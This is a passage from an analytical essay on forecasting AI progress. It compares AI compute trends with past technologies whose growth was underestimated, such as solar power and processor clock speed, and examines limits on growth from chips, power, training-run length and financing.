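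The single curve failed within weeks. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released two months after the supposed midpoint, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of less than about five hours. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the next model released did not fit the curve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

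Such failures are common when someone fits an S-curve early. METR points out that the left side of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low on average, and that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. So forecasters who correctly believe that growth must level off will tend to underpredict if they estimate the ceiling from the data.

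### The case against counting on substitution

Substitution is much easier to see afterwards than in advance. A chart of stacked S-curves shows only the successors that arrived, and the examples rarely come from fields where none did. Farmer and Lafond found that cost trends tend to persist, but they had first dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because these showed no statistically significant improvement.

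Successors can also come late or not at all. In Astral Codex Ten's list of the discoveries that led to today's language models, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, from modern deep learning. In aviation, the speed record kept rising after jets replaced propellers, but it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster.

Some quantities have a limit that no new driver of growth can raise. An epidemic stops growing exponentially when too few people are left to infect, and a benchmark score cannot pass 100%. A new driver could more plausibly replace a slowing one for effective compute, which can grow through algorithms as well as spending.

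*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to extrapolation more generally. Anyone who extrapolated a fast-growing company's sales far enough would conclude that it will take over the world economy. People reject that conclusion because they know what will stop the company, which the sales chart doesn't show. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to a forecast that growth will stop, which must also give a cause and a date.

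Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the version used there, a trend that has run for *a* years has a *t* / (*a* + *t*) chance of changing within the next *t* years. For an AI trend that began in 2019, this gave a 22% chance of a change within two years of 2026. The same formula gives 42% within five years. The change could also be an acceleration, so even this default leaves a good deal of room for error in both directions.

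The rule is also hard to reconcile with the idea that new approaches are ready. The language model was nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for another advance as important. Astral Codex Ten expects faster progress because many more people now work on AI research, but a wait of a few months and a wait of nine years lead to very different five-year forecasts.

Forecasters who give some weight to a slowdown can underpredict growth every year until it happens, even if they are unbiased. Suppose that growth is 1.0 and has a 20% chance each year of dropping to 0.5. The average of the possible outcomes is 0.9, so a forecaster who predicts 0.9 will be 0.1 too low in every year that growth holds and 0.4 too high in the year that it drops. Over many such cases the errors cancel out, but anyone who checks before the drop will find only small underpredictions. Unbiased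 forecasting is a much less plausible explanation for an error as large as Cotra's, 0.47 orders of magnitude a year. She would have needed to give about a 90% chance, every year, to growth being only half its actual rate.

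## What happened to other technologies whose growth was repeatedly underestimated?

Forecasters underestimated some other fast-moving technologies long enough ago that we can now see how the error developed. Solar power grew faster than official projections for about two decades. Processor clock speeds also exceeded forecasts for years, but stalled just after the chip industry had come to expect rapid growth.

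A slowdown is useful for this comparison only if forecasters had underestimated the trend beforehand. Clock speed meets that condition, but DNA sequencing and hard disks, two other well-known slowdowns, do not.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an influential World Energy Outlook every year. According to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed, the editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would install between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, but it installed 50 gigawatts.

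In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the agency made the same error year after year. In each new edition, the agency started from the latest figure for annual installations but still assumed that installations would stay roughly constant in the years ahead.

The energy supplied by solar panels had grown by about 44% a year for thirty years, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. A forecast of constant annual installations instead makes total capacity grow in a straight line. If installations grow by 44% a year, they will be six times the forecast after five years, even if the forecast's starting point was accurate.

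Forecasters also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of the annual fall in the cost of solar installations between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, a 15% annual fall cuts the cost by four fifths, compared with about a quarter at 2.6%.

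### Why official solar projections stayed too low

The IEA (2020) replied in the frequently asked questions for its *World Energy Outlook 2020* that the Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". The Outlook presents scenarios of what would happen under stated assumptions. Koomey's comparison uses the New Policies Scenario, which covered policies that governments had adopted or announced. If governments later introduced more generous subsidies, solar could grow more than the scenario showed even if the agency's calculations were correct.

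Readers can easily miss this distinction. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) points out that the agency has also called the Outlook "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports the same warning in a more recent Outlook, which also brought back a scenario in which governments abandon their planned policies.

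The reply accounts for part of the gap, but three pieces of evidence suggest that the agency and other modellers also misjudged the technology.

- **Generous assumptions did not fix the costs.** Way and colleagues compared actual solar costs with IEA and other projections from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. Even these projections were consistently too high, so cautious assumptions about policy cannot explain the error.
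- **Commercial forecasters were too low as well.** In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 gigawatts of new solar in 2021, and it later raised this to between 160 and 209, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024, and the industry soon passed that. These errors were smaller than the IEA's, but they went in the same direction.
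- **The Outlooks were good on energy demand.** pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) covers a study of the Outlooks published from 1993 to 2022. The study found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, pv magazine reports, while those for solar were far too low. This is weaker evidence, because demand changes slowly and depends less on subsidies.

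Way and colleagues found another cause of the underestimates in the integrated assessment models. Many of these models use Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. As solar panels get cheaper, more of them are built in the model, which lowers their cost further. Without limits, modelled solar capacity may grow faster than seems physically or politically possible, so modellers capped the speed of construction and set a floor on costs.

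Modellers limited how far solar costs could fall in their projections, with little evidence for where to set the limits. Such limits always push a projection towards slower progress, and actual costs fell below one after another. A forecast from 2010 that simply applied Wright's law came much closer to 2020 costs than the IEA or any of the integrated assessment models did.

Modellers have since come to expect roughly the right rate of decline in solar costs, but many of their scenarios start from outdated costs that are too high. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compared its own statistical forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models. About 85% of the scenarios still had solar costs above the paper's median forecast, and several assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. When Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the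 starting costs, most scenarios agreed well with their forecast.

### Batteries and wind

McKerracher of BloombergNEF reports that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That is a fall of about 16% a year. Way and colleagues report that energy models also systematically overestimated battery costs, although the size of that error is less well documented than for solar.

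Battery makers have had several ways to cut prices. In 2025 battery metals became more expensive, yet pack prices fell by 8%. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes this to surplus factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper chemistry.

The decline in battery prices has slowed. Lithium-ion pack prices fell 8% in 2025, after falling 20% the year before, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports that BloombergNEF forecast a fall of only 3% for 2026. Surplus capacity is also a less durable cause of falling prices than better chemistry, because prices can recover once manufacturers stop competing to fill idle factories. It is too early to tell whether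 the slowdown is temporary or the trend is ending.

Wind power shows how a trend can slow while its main driver continues. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a larger share of the total cost, which therefore falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that builders saved money by using larger turbines, which are harder to install.

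For solar, installation and other costs have fallen as fast as panel costs, at about 12% a year. If these trends continue, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They expect wind to cost $43 and to approach a floor of about $35. Unlike the floors in older solar models, this one is based on measured costs that have stayed flat, but it holds only if nobody finds a cheaper way to install turbines.

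Energy models also used to overestimate the cost of wind. The recent scenarios are spread fairly evenly around Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast for wind, so that bias may be gone. But this compares one set of predictions with another, and the outcome is still unknown.

### Clock speed

A processor works in regular steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. For a long time, raising clock speed was one of the main ways to make computers faster.

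Chipmakers at first underestimated how much they could improve their chips. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996), by Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, compared forecasts from 1989 with what Intel had built since. *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short* (Coffee, 2006) checked a ten-year forecast from a 1995 talk. Later forecasts were much bolder. They include those in the chip industry's shared roadmap, presented in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), and one that Pat Gelsinger made when he was Intel's chief technology officer, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014).

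| Forecaster | Forecast made in | Target year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1989 | 1996 | 0.15 GHz | 0.2 GHz |
| Coffee | 1995 | 2005 | 0.87 GHz | at least 2 GHz |
| Yu | 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| Industry roadmap | 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger | 2002 | 2010 | 30 GHz | about 4 GHz |

Coffee had thought the 1995 forecast was daring. The conventional wisdom was that Intel's chip designs had become too complex for clock speeds to keep rising at the old rate. Yu's team had expected clock speeds of 0.25 GHz in 2000, but by 1996 Yu had raised the forecast to 0.9 GHz. Even that was probably too low, since the roadmap included 1.7 GHz chips for 2001.

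By then the industry had learned to extrapolate from past growth, and Gelsinger's forecast of 30 GHz was roughly what the previous fifteen years implied. But in October 2004 Intel gave up its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). *Current Limitations and Future Challenges* (Baer, 2012) dates the plateau in peak clock speeds to 2003.

Yu's forecast for 2006 was almost exactly right, but only because growth was first faster than predicted and then stopped. The roadmap's editors kept expecting growth of about 17% a year until 2007, when they cut the rate to 8%. They later cut it to about 4%.

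### Why clock speed stalled while transistor counts kept rising

For decades, smaller transistors made higher speeds possible without making chips hotter. National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains this with a result that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. Suppose that designers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor κ, typically about 1.4 for each new generation of chips. Then κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch κ times as fast, and each switch uses 1/κ³ of the energy. The heat from each square millimetre changes by:

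κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

So designers could double the number of transistors and run them 40% faster, and the chip would give off no more heat than before.

In practice, designers raised clock speeds even faster than this by dividing the processor's work into shorter steps. A step lasted 60 to 90 basic switching delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003 or 2004. Designers could make this gain only once, because each step has to contain some work, and it also made chips hotter.

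Then voltages stopped falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volt that designers take off the voltage at which the transistor turns on. By the early 2000s the leaks had become a noticeable share of a chip's power, so designers could no longer cut the voltage much. With a fixed voltage, a smaller transistor's energy per switch falls only to 1/κ, and the sum becomes:

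κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ² ≈ 2

If speed had kept improving at the old rate, each new generation of processors would have doubled the heat from the same area. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip, and the fastest processors were already close to that limit.

Transistors could still shrink, however, so their number kept rising. Designers used the extra transistors to put several slower processors, or cores, on each chip. Making a single processor faster increases its power use disproportionately. With the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as its i486 but use 23 times the power. Several slower cores can therefore do more work within the same power limit, if programmers can divide the work between them. The work of training a neural network divides well, so the growth of AI's training compute did not depend on faster clocks.

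Engineers had foreseen the problem. Yu wrote in 1996 that power was an area "crying out for breakthrough thinking", and in 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed an Intel research laboratory, showed how quickly chips were approaching the heat density of a nuclear reactor. But earlier warnings about other limits had been wrong. People had predicted the end of optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, as early as 1977, and chipmakers were still using it in 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Forecasters therefore could not easily tell from a warning alone whether a limit was real.

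### Two slowdowns that do not fit

The cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster after January 2008, when laboratories moved to machines that read many fragments of DNA at once. Sequencing a human genome cost $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to US National Human Genome Research Institute figures summarised in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

Some forecasts proved too optimistic when the fall in sequencing costs slowed. In 2010 a genome cost less than $40,000, the price seemed to be falling tenfold a year, and a speaker quoted in Physics Today (2010) expected a $1,000 genome within a couple of years. Similar earlier predictions had already failed. The cost did not reach about $1,000 until the middle of the decade. From 2010 to 2022 it fell by about 30% a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years. Forecasters may have missed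 the sudden drop of 2008, but the best-documented forecasts overestimated how fast the cost would fall.

The same is true of hard disks. Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, is the expectation that the data stored on each square inch of disk will more than double every two years. In 2009 Kryder forecast that a small two-disk drive would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020. *Kryder's law of ever cheaper storage disproven* (2014), from the technology site The Register, calculated that density would have to increase 44-fold in the remaining six years to meet that forecast.

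Storage costs had already begun to fall more slowly in 2010, before floods in Thailand disrupted disk production in 2011. By 2014 they were more than seven times what the old trend implied, according to DSHR's Blog (2017), which the storage specialist David Rosenthal writes. The industry then expected new recording technologies to restore the trend, but manufacturers kept postponing them (DSHR's Blog, 2016). Like the chip industry, these forecasters extended a fast trend and predicted too much progress when it slowed, but there is no clear record that they had predicted too little before.

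### What separated the lasting trends from the one that stopped

Solar power and batteries kept improving, while processor clock speed stalled near a limit that engineers could measure. They knew how much heat a chip produced, how much heat air cooling could remove, and how fast the gap between the two was closing. The cost floors in the solar models had no such basis, and actual costs fell below them. A claim that electricity or chips will stop AI progress needs to be supported by measurements like those for clock speed.

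The number of routes to improvement also mattered, and it depends partly on what forecasters measure. The price of solar power can fall because of better panels, larger factories or quicker installation. Processor clock speed could rise through faster transistors or shorter steps, but heat limited both. When clock speed stalled, chipmakers improved performance by adding cores. Similarly, Tom's Hardware reports that disk drives doubled in capacity between 2016 and 2021 while the density of the data on them hardly changed. Trends in a result that people want, such as cheap electricity or storage, can therefore outlast trends in one way of achieving it. AI benchmark scores are closer to results, while training compute is one of the means.

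Growing demand explains less of a technology's progress than it seems to. Cheaper solar panels sold in larger numbers, and the sales helped pay for further improvement. But chip sales also funded improvement. Intel had expected to sell about three million Pentium processors in 1995 and sold close to 60 million, and it was building $2 billion factories that would have cost $200 million a decade earlier. Even with that money, chipmakers could not make transistors leak less current at low voltage. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and batteries have grown since, yet its costs rose.

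Whether forecasters changed their method determined the direction of their errors, but not how long the trends lasted. The IEA kept assuming a constant rate of solar installation, so its forecasts stayed too low. Chip forecasters stopped being cautious and began extrapolating the trend, so their forecasts were too high when clock speeds stalled. Of the five futures described earlier, solar followed the one in which nothing changes, and clock speed followed the one in which forecasters adapt and then growth slows.

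Three cases are weak evidence of how often a repeatedly underestimated trend goes on beating forecasts. If we start by treating every share of such trends from zero to 100% as equally likely, then after seeing two that did and one that did not, the 90% range for the share still runs from about 25% to 90%. Even that range overstates how much the cases show, because it assumes they are independent and randomly chosen. Solar and batteries both depend heavily on Chinese manufacturing and on climate policy, and people remember all three cases because the forecasts were so badly wrong. With so few cases, it is also easy to find features after the fact that separate the trends that kept beating forecasts from the one that did not.

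Tests of mechanical forecasts, such as Farmer and Lafond's on past technology costs, have larger samples. Way and colleagues report that the errors in such tests were about as large as the method predicted, even for forecasts 20 years ahead. That is good evidence for extending a steady trend with realistic error margins. But the tests measure how well a formula predicts costs, so they can't show how often human forecasters who have been too low for years are too low again.

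## Can spending and computing power keep growing this fast?

Whether AI's computing power can keep growing depends on how fast demand for chips, electricity and money is approaching the supply. People often quote a single growth rate for "AI compute", but several quantities are growing at different speeds:

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |
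| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 0.60 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 0.48 |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 |

The rates for training runs and chip sales come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The other rates come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which gives the growth of the largest data centre as a doubling every seven months.

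Estimates of how fast training runs are growing depend on which models researchers include. The fivefold rate is for the five largest language models at any time, with a 90% range of four to six. Epoch AI found a 4.2-fold rate for a broader set of models since 2018, and the audit of Cotra's model used about 3.6. All of these are well above the 2.5-fold rate for chip sales.

Computing power has grown faster than spending, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a developer that triples its spending in a year gets about 4.5 times as much computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

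### How training runs outgrow the supply of chips

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times each chip's operations per second, times the length of the run. Epoch AI found that since 2018, the number of chips has grown by a factor of about 1.69 a year, their speed by 1.41, and the length of runs by 1.53. The first two factors together grew about 2.4 times a year, roughly matching current growth in chip sales. Longer runs therefore explain much of the gap between growth in training compute and growth in the chip supply.

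A developer can also put a larger share of the world's chips into one run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way. If runs stop getting longer but their compute still grows fivefold a year while installed capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share has to double every year. It would reach 10% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030, and in 2031 a single run would need more capacity than the world has.

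No developer is close to having that many. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and about half of that went to serving customers.

Developers can raise their shares of the world's AI chips for a while, because other companies still use most of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had been using. This gave Anthropic computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips without adding to the world's supply.

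In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five, leaving little room to keep growing faster than the total.

After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To quadruple the world's compute every year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold each year, even if chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, yearly spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that spending could feasibly grow this fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

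Chips can also do more operations per second if they store each number with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 8-bit training is probably now standard for the largest models, so developers have already used most of this gain. They could try even shorter numbers, but 8 bits can be halved only three times before reaching a single bit.

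### When longer runs stop paying

A developer that starts training today is stuck with today's methods and, in the simplest case, today's chips. If it waits, it gets better methods and chips but has less time to train before its deadline. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best compromise between starting early and waiting.

Let chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and let the run last *L* years. A delay of one week makes the remaining weeks more productive by a fraction *g*/52. It also costs one week out of 52 × *L*, a fraction 1/(52 × *L*) of the run. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and the two are equal when:

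*L* = 1/*g*

Epoch AI later applied this rule with newer growth rates. The performance that a dollar buys was growing 1.35-fold a year, a continuous rate of ln 1.35 = 0.30. Algorithmic efficiency was growing threefold, a rate of ln 3 = 1.10. So:

*L* = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

A longer run would do worse than one that a competitor started later with better methods. The 90% range for this limit is 6 to 14 months, and most of the uncertainty comes from the speed of algorithmic progress. If only chips improved, and at the slower price trend of the 2022 analysis, the limit would be more than three and a half years.

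Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4 times a year. On that trend, it will reach the limit on training time around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would sooner reach the point where they can't increase their share of chips any further.

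Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that, according to recent reports, frontier training had settled at around two months. If so, lengthening runs from two months to 8.6 would multiply compute by 4.3, less than one year of growth at the fivefold rate.

The rule also fits badly when developers rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. An owner wants to keep its chips busy, but a renter can wait for better methods and then use many more chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues therefore thought their limits were probably too long.

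### Chips, power and communication delay

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. This would produce a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each physical constraint would allow by then:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
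| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It also considered the supply of training data. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely feasible, and that electricity supply would be the first limit reached.

So far developers are roughly on course. No leading developer now publishes its training compute, and the largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. The 2026 figure is an informal estimate, based on how many chips a developer could plausibly have used for three months. It is about 65 times GPT-4's training compute, or fourfold growth a year since GPT-4's release in 2023.

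From there, growth of 3.5 times a year would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. At five times a year, the largest run would be about 8 × 10²⁹. So growth in training compute can slow noticeably and still meet the 2024 study's projection.

**Power.** The study's baseline was Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used about 27 megawatts for 72 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger, but the study projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. The power needed would then rise about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. Without longer runs, it would be closer to 17 gigawatts.

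Power supply has so far grown faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate was that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, with about 10 of them going to the largest company. OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects to pass 10 in 2027, three years ahead of that estimate. That plan could slip, but Epoch AI finds that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

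A developer may still struggle to find 6 gigawatts in one place. The largest data centres today have about one gigawatt of power, so a training run of this size would probably have to span several sites. The 2024 study found that building fast enough links between sites was feasible and would be easier than obtaining the power.

**Chips.** The study predicted that two steps in chip production would limit output: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirms that these were the bottlenecks in 2025. Memory's share of spending on chip components has also risen, from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

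Even so, there should be enough chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If developers get 40% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, the run needs the equivalent of about 16 million H100s for six months. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock only doubles each year, it will reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and the run will need 2.5% of it, the same share that a frontier run used in 2025.

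**Communication delay.** During training, a model processes one batch of data and adjusts its internal numbers before starting the next. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and chips have to exchange results along the way. This takes a minimum amount of time however many chips a developer adds. Developers can use larger batches so that training needs fewer adjustments, but beyond a certain size this brings little benefit. The study estimated the resulting limit at 3 × 10³⁰ operations or more, at least 15 times the run projected for 2030. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the low end of that estimate around 2032.

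None of these limits is as firm as the heat limit on clock speed, because companies can build power stations and memory factories if they have enough time and money.

### Who pays

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI. At that price, six gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, close to the $200 billion that *AI in 2030* projected for the largest training clusters at the end of the decade.

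Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Their capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts had expected less. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

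Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle can't keep paying for this growth out of current income alone. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, their combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's later that year. The Next Web reports that Amazon's had already fallen to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

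A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. All five companies were still profitable in early 2026. But when free cash flow is negative, further growth depends on savings or outside investors. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*.

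Investors have also lent against the future revenue of AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a build-out that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $35 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15 billion for five data centres.

Lenders accepted much of this risk only because suppliers shared it. Broadcom, which sells the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt, and Google backs the data-centre rents. The largest backed portion of the chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unbacked portion, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. The deal is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but it also means that Anthropic's suppliers would lose money if it failed.

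### Can AI revenue sustain the build-out?

Revenue has grown fast enough to make the spending look reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By August 2026 it was $105 billion. *AI in 2030* assumed that revenue would triple each year, and revenue has grown faster than that. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter, while its annual revenue rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

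Demand for compute also still exceeds supply despite record capital spending, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, although it normally falls as newer chips arrive.

Sceptics compare AI revenue with investment. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, puts direct AI revenue at about 15% of AI capital spending. He also cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its infrastructure.

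Data centres last for years, so one year's revenue doesn't have to cover one year's spending. If they last five years on average, the $1.4 trillion that hyperscalers spent from 2024 to 2026 works out to about $290 billion a year. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. That revenue falls short of the annual cost even before electricity and salaries, though some of the spending was not for AI. If revenue doubled once more, it would cover the $290 billion, but spending is also still rising.

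Competition could slow revenue growth. OpenAI's losses grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it cut prices on two recent models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. The surge in revenue may also be temporary. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to win many customers at once, as ChatGPT did earlier, and that growth could slow once those customers have adopted them. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

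Revenue can probably support the spending planned for the next year or two, but it can't support the recent growth rate for long. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years. Unless AI transforms the economy before then, revenue growth will slow, and growth in compute spending will slow with it.

Governments and developers could also deliberately slow the build-out. Epoch AI lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend before 2030. A government could limit the size of training runs or refuse permits for data centres, and leading developers could agree to limit the pace of training. Such decisions could take effect within months and would not show up beforehand in data on chips or cash flow. Their effect would depend on what they covered, since a cap on the size of individual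 training runs would still let developers use the same chips for experiments.

### Which slowdowns are already visible

Growth in chip sales has clearly slowed. The computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

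Growth in the size of final training runs also faltered in 2025. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. But OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it moved compute from the final run to other research.

Other slowdowns appear only in plans and forecasts. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, which matches the seven-month doubling trend. If that trend continued, the largest site in January 2028 would have a capacity of about 5.2 million H100s, but the largest that Epoch AI lists for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Because such sites take about two years to build, anything larger would probably have to be under construction already, although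 Epoch AI may not have found every project.

Analysts expect a much sharper slowdown in spending. Their consensus, as reported by Vanguard, is that hyperscalers' capital spending will rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. The total computing capacity of the chips sold each year would still grow, because the same money buys more performance each year, but by about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5. The flat forecast resembles the IEA's assumption that solar installations would stay constant, and the analysts raised their 2026 forecast by half in six months.

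If training compute eventually grows only as fast as chip sales do now, its growth will fall from about fivefold a year to about 2.5-fold (from 0.70 to 0.40 orders of magnitude). A forecaster who extended the fivefold trend through four such years would overestimate training compute by a factor of 16. Forecasters who expect the slowdown too early will underestimate it, as the superforecasters of 2022 did.

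## Will algorithms keep improving if computing power grows more slowly?

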